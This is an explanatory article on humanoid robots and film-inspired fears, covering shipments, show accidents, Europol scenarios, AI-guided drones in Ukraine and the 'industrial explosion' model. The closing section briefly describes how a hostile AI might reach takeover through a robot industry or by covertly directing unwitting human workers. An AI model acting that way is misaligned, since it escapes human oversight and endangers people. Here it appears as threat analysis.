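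Robots that deal with visitors accounted for most of the recent growth in humanoid robot shipments. IT之家's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that AGIBOT, the largest maker, should have about 1,000 robots in China's Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. UBTECH sells lifelike models for reception desks and exhibitions. Galbot runs robots in shops, and its pharmacy project with the delivery company Meituan has gone from a trial to daily operation. Unitree sells mostly to laboratories, schools and entertainers. Some AGIBOT robots load machines and assemble parts in factories, but Counterpoint says industrial and warehouse work is still mostly at the trial stage and expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

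### How a humanoid robot is controlled

A robot that dances or performs martial arts is usually repeating a routine. Engineers train the movements in simulation until the robot can make them without falling. During the show, it corrects its balance but does not need to detect the audience. In other cases, a person steers the robot with a handheld controller, or wears a headset and gloves so that the robot copies their movements.

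A robot that does a job by itself often uses a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the bottle in the bin". The model produces a short series of movements, for example target joint angles for the next second. The robot carries out some of them, and the model then calculates the next series from new camera images. A separate, much faster controller turns the target angles into motor power and keeps the robot upright.

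Developers train a model that controls a robot largely on recordings of people steering robots through the tasks it must learn. Making these recordings is slow and expensive, and no existing collection of robot movements is comparable to the text on the internet. China's government has set up "robot schools" to gather this kind of data, which helps explain why Chinese customers buy so many humanoids. Many of the robots counted as sales are therefore used to produce training data.

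Hardware also limits what robots can do. Zonebourse's *Demain, tous remplacés ?* puts a pair of hands at more than 20 percent of a robot's hardware cost, because each hand needs many small motors or a system of cables. A battery lasts about two hours in industrial work, and the robot has to shed the heat from dozens of motors. In industry, robots mainly move bins of about 20 kilograms, though Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Tesla are testing robots that use tools.

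Reliability matters more for a robot than for a chatbot, because a robot that makes a mistake can drop things or stop a production line. A robot that moves one bin every 30 seconds and succeeds 99 percent of the time would fail about once every 50 minutes, or more than twice per battery charge, and someone would have to be there to pick up the bin.

When *Terminator 2* returned to French cinemas in September 2026, two roboticists at the CNRS, France's national research centre, compared its machines with today's in CNRS Le journal's *Terminator II avait-il raison ?* (2026). According to Clubic's *Terminator 2 a 35 ans et ressort au cinéma* (2026), which summarises the article, most humanoids still struggle to open a slightly heavy door. At the humanoid games in Beijing, robots ran the 100 metres in record time, but many finished in a crash mat and some caught fire. Boston Dynamics' newest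 Atlas robot can turn its head all the way round, which no person can do, but no robot can repair itself as a human body does, let alone as the film's T-1000 does.

Opening a door is a better test of a humanoid robot than sprinting. A robot can rehearse nearly the same running movement on a flat track thousands of times, but it can't know how hard a door will resist until it touches the handle. Real humanoids do worst in the places where film Terminators are most frightening, such as unfamiliar buildings full of people and obstacles.

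### Accidents told as an uprising

On 21 March 2026 a robot was dancing in a roped-off area in China's Shaanxi province when its outstretched arm hit a boy in the face. Handlers pulled the robot away, but it carried on dancing in the middle of the ring. One widely seen post joked, "Robot uprising also start small". NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026) identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1, which weighs about 35 kilograms and costs from $13,500.

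In early June a G1 humanoid robot kicked a kindergarten boy in the stomach during a martial arts show at a park in Xinjiang. The boy had leaned in close during a spinning kick and was not seriously hurt, according to Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*. The Indian Express took the headline of *One software update away from Terminator* (2026) from a post about the clip. Republic World's *Terminator Movies Were Right* called the kick an "unprovoked attack". But the boy's parents said that staff had been steering the robot, and that those in charge showed no concern and did not help, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026).

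The robot did not choose to kick the boy, whether it was playing back a routine or copying an operator. In both incidents the organisers had let spectators stand within reach of a machine that was swinging its limbs. Calling this an attack makes people wonder what the robot wanted instead of who should have moved the crowd back. The robots' failure to stop after hitting a child is a real defect, but it is nearly the reverse of the film's danger, because the Terminator pursues people it recognises, while the G1 carried on as if nobody had been there.

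In July the Chinese company EngineAI held a fighting tournament in Shenzhen for its T800, a robot 1.73 metres tall. According to Geo News' *China hosts world's first humanoid robot MMA tournament* (2026), more than 200 teams entered, and the 32 finalists each received the same model, added their own software and improvements, and competed for a share of about $1.48 million. In the opening fight, a kick knocked off one robot's head, but the robot kept fighting. The Russian site Sibnet reports that it could do so because the T800 has sensors and computers in its body, and that teams either steer their robots by hand or use their own AI.

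SecurityLab, another Russian site, announced in its headline that the machine uprising had begun in the ring. This time the robot's maker had invited the comparison, since Sherman (2026), in *Humanoid robot keeps fighting, even after his block was knocked off!*, notes that EngineAI seems to have named the robot after the Terminator model. Figure went further in October. *Ces robots finissent comme le Terminator, et ce n’est pas une blague*, published by Phonandroid, describes how the company trained its retired robots to jump into a vat of molten metal, as the T-800 does at the end of *Terminator 2*, and then turned the metal into souvenirs. Neither company seems to expect the film to scare buyers away.

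### Europol's riots of 2035

In December 2025, Europol, the European Union's police agency, published *The Unmanned Future(s)*, a 48-page report on what policing might look like in 2035. In one scenario, people who have lost their jobs to machines riot, smash robots and demand that society "put people first". In others, criminals hijack care robots to spy on families or groom children, and gangs fight one another with drones. *Europol imagines robot crime waves in 2035* (Hart, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said the agency couldn't predict the future but was trying to anticipate plausible scenarios.

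In all of these scenarios the attackers are people, and in the riots they attack the robots. Stevens (2025), in *EU police warn of looming 'Robocop-style dystopia' within decade*, nevertheless presented the report as a warning of a world like that of another film, *RoboCop*. heise online's *Drones and robots in crime fighting* covered the same report under a headline about the limitations Europol sees in police use of robots. The report is long and wide-ranging enough to allow both stories, but only Stevens's makes the reader think of robots out of control.

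The roboticists Hart interviewed accepted some of the scenarios and doubted others. Martim Brandão of King's College London thought it plausible that criminals would use hacked home robots for surveillance and blackmail, since similar incidents had already happened, but he knew of no evidence for violent revolts against automation. Giovanni Luca Masala of the University of Kent said that adoption would depend on cost and mass production as well as technology. For the riots to happen, many people would also have to lose work to robots by 2035, which would require the slow progress in factories to speed up.

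### Falls, hacking and jobs

The most immediate danger from a humanoid robot is that it will fall on someone or hit them. Cutting the power to a factory arm usually makes it safe, because brakes hold the arm in place. A walking robot stays up only by constantly adjusting its balance, so cutting its power makes it collapse, possibly onto the person who cut it. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization began work on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

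A workplace standard would not by itself protect children at a show, because workers are trained and a factory can keep untrained people out, while a theme park invites them in. Keeping visitors at a distance is the simplest protection. In a warehouse, it would be a fault for a robot to keep going without its head, even though crowds enjoy this in a fight. A robot could also be set to crouch when it loses its main sensors or, provided it can detect people reliably, when someone comes within reach.

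A robot in a home or hospital also carries cameras and microphones and usually connects to the internet. An intruder could watch through it and, if able to send it commands, move it. Robots of one model tend to share software, so a single weakness could expose thousands at once. Brandão criticised Europol for leaving out the danger that police and intelligence agencies would use such weaknesses themselves, which worried him more than terrorists did. The harm comes from whoever gets access rather than from the robot's own intentions, whether that is a thief, a government or, after the break-in at Hugging Face, possibly an AI agent.

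Humanoid robots will not cause mass unemployment soon. IDC expects makers to ship more than 750,000 in 2030, according to 聯合新聞網's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台* (2026). If each of those robots worked day and night and replaced three people, they would take about 2.3 million jobs, less than 0.1% of the world's total. Local effects could be far larger, for instance in a town where one warehouse employs a fifth of the workers. AI software can replace office workers without robots, and it is the likelier cause of large job losses in the next few years.

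### Weapons that choose targets

The risk closest to *The Terminator* comes from machines that look nothing like people, such as the small drones in Ukraine that already use AI for the last stretch of an attack. A pilot picks the target, and software then guides the drone to it even if jamming cuts the radio link. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), drawing on a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that this raises the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. One or two drones are then enough where eight or nine were needed before. One company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100.

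In April 2026, Ukraine captured a Russian position using robots and drones, with no infantry. Such an operation is called "unmanned" because the soldiers are elsewhere, but people may still make the decisions. CSIS found that people had steered the ground robots by remote control in a similar operation in December 2024, and that no system in regular use found, chose and attacked targets entirely by itself.

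In June New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a possible exception. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads a Ukrainian drone company, said a unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar had tested ten quadcopters about two years earlier. The drones flew three to five kilometres to the front, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched an area and attacked whatever it found. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

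The evidence for this is thin. According to HuffPost Greece's summary of the interview, nobody has footage of the strikes. Drones with human pilots later found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck, and the unit concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them. Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test, and he sells drones. But he has little obvious reason to invent a test that broke Ukraine's ban on using AI in the final stage of choosing and hitting a target. He said that officials were discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the ban. A Ukrainian commander quoted by InternetUA said that his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions.

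A Russian attack a month later left better evidence. On 6 July a small drone flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two other people. Digi24's *În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul*, relaying the New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators recovered an Nvidia computer from the drone. Its data was not encrypted, so they could see the images it used as landmarks. Russian operators had programmed the drone to attack that petrol station, and the AI, trained to recognise gas tanks, had selected the exact point of impact. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said these might be the first documented deaths of Ukrainian civilians from a Russian drone with this kind of AI targeting.

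*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) and many other news reports called the drone fully autonomous. *Un drone entièrement piloté par l'IA tue 3 Ukrainiens*, on a French site for programmers, presented it as an omen of robots exterminating people. The colonel in charge of the city's air defences said that within a few years everyone would be living in *The Terminator*. The reports overstated what the investigators found, which was that people chose the petrol station and the software chose where to hit it. If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the drone in Terminator mode had far more freedom, because people chose an area and the software chose whom to kill.

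There is no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon that would settle which of these drones count. A more useful distinction may be whether anyone can call off the attack. Kokhanovskyy said that his drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. If the soldiers below had surrendered, or a family had driven into the area, nobody could have known or intervened. The people who launched the drones had given up the ability to correct them, though the drones were not rebelling. Jamming gives every army a reason to do the same, because the enemy can't cut off a drone that needs no radio link.

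### Could robots run away?

An intelligence explosion could run on software and a fixed stock of chips, but a physical version would need machines that make more machines. *The Industrial Explosion*, which Davidson and Hadshar (2025) call a rough research note, explains how this might happen. Once robots can do all the physical work in an economy, they can build factories that make more robots, and those robots can build more factories. The whole network of mines, chip plants and assembly lines would copy itself, though no single robot would, and most of its machines would probably not look human.

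Davidson and Hadshar expect this to start later than an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first. Data on physical tasks is expensive, and the tasks are more varied than those in AI research. A company that has trained a good AI model can run millions of copies straight away, but a company with a perfect robot design would need years to build millions of robots.

They divide the process into three stages:

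1. AI directs human workers, perhaps through phones with cameras and microphones. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better workers could double output, better-run companies could triple it, and people who move from office work to manual work could double it again, for about a tenfold gain.
2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories reproduce themselves.
3. Machines on a very small scale take over, because small things can be built faster than large ones.

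With today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour, they estimate that the number of robots could double in about a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. As production grows, robots should become cheaper to make, as solar panels and chips have. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data for robots themselves, so they looked at other industries and concluded that the stock of robots would probably double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Starting with a doubling time of one year, this gives the following:

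| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time until the stock doubles in under a week | Growth in the stock by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 years | 64-fold |
| 3 | about 6 years | about 260,000-fold |
| 5 | about 10 years | about a billionfold |

As in the growth equation for AI, the doubling times could not keep shrinking for ever, and Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate a lower limit. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, so Davidson and Hadshar think machines might eventually do the same. They admit that the comparison may not hold, because a fruit fly may be too simple to rebuild an economy.

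The most obvious objection is that energy and raw materials would run short. If the process began with a million robots, the middle row of the table would end with about 260 billion. At 500 watts each, they would use more than six times as much energy as the world does now. The last row would need about 25,000 times current world use, more than the thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase that Davidson and Hadshar think possible, though smaller machines might need less power. They reply that shortages have never stopped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used less and mined better. That is true, but people had decades to do so, and an economy that doubles every year would have to find each substitute within months.

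A second objection is that governments and local communities could refuse permission for the factories, as some already have for data centres. Davidson and Hadshar accept that people may choose to stop at any stage. Their colleagues at Forethought answer in *How fast is post-AGI growth?* that competition makes restraint hard to sustain, as it does in the race to build AI. Their guest used government tables of what each industry buys from every other to estimate that an economy would double roughly every year if labour cost nothing, even with heavy regulation. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches the same result by the same method, so it adds less support than a separate method would.

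A third doubt is that all of these estimates assume AI that can do any job, in a body that can do any physical task, and neither exists in late 2026. IDC's forecast for 2030 implies that shipments of humanoids will nearly double every year. That growth alone wouldn't show that the second stage had begun, because people will build most of those robots and the doublings will last only as long as customers want to buy them. A better sign of an industrial explosion would be a fall in the number of people needed to make each robot, across the whole supply chain, including mining.

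If the process did begin, the order in which countries reached it would matter a great deal. Forethought's paper *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to build the most capable AI and still win the race to industrial dominance. China makes nearly all the world's humanoids, so the question is practical, although its lead in robots that greet visitors may not carry over to robots that run factories.

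### Bodies that are not robots

Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to an AI takeover depend on new physical infrastructure, such as automated factories and weapons, so a faster industrial explosion could bring a takeover sooner. Films about robot uprisings are right at least that a hostile AI would be far more dangerous if it controlled a large robot industry.

An AI without robots could still get people to do physical work for it, and Davidson and Hadshar's first stage relies on this arrangement. If such a system pursued harmful aims, each worker might do something ordinary, such as delivering a package or repairing a machine, without knowing what it was for. Watching humanoid robots for signs of an uprising would not reveal this.

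As the film also suggests, the decisive mistake could be a human one. According to Clubic, the CNRS roboticists point to the scene in which military commanders are ready to give Skynet full power during a crisis. They argue that political and economic choices shape robotics, and that research on humanoids should continue within clear limits. Their argument applies more strongly to weapons than to humanoids, because armies have a strong incentive to remove the human operator and face no pressure from customers.

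The French army plans to put its first robotic combat unit, Pendragon, into service in the summer of 2027, with about a dozen ground robots and 70 drones able to carry out missions entirely by themselves. General Jacques de Montgros, the head of the army, told the news agency AFP in November that the first aim was to learn. In the interview, carried by Boursorama's *On tatonne* (2026), he said everyone has far more questions than answers about AI and autonomous systems.
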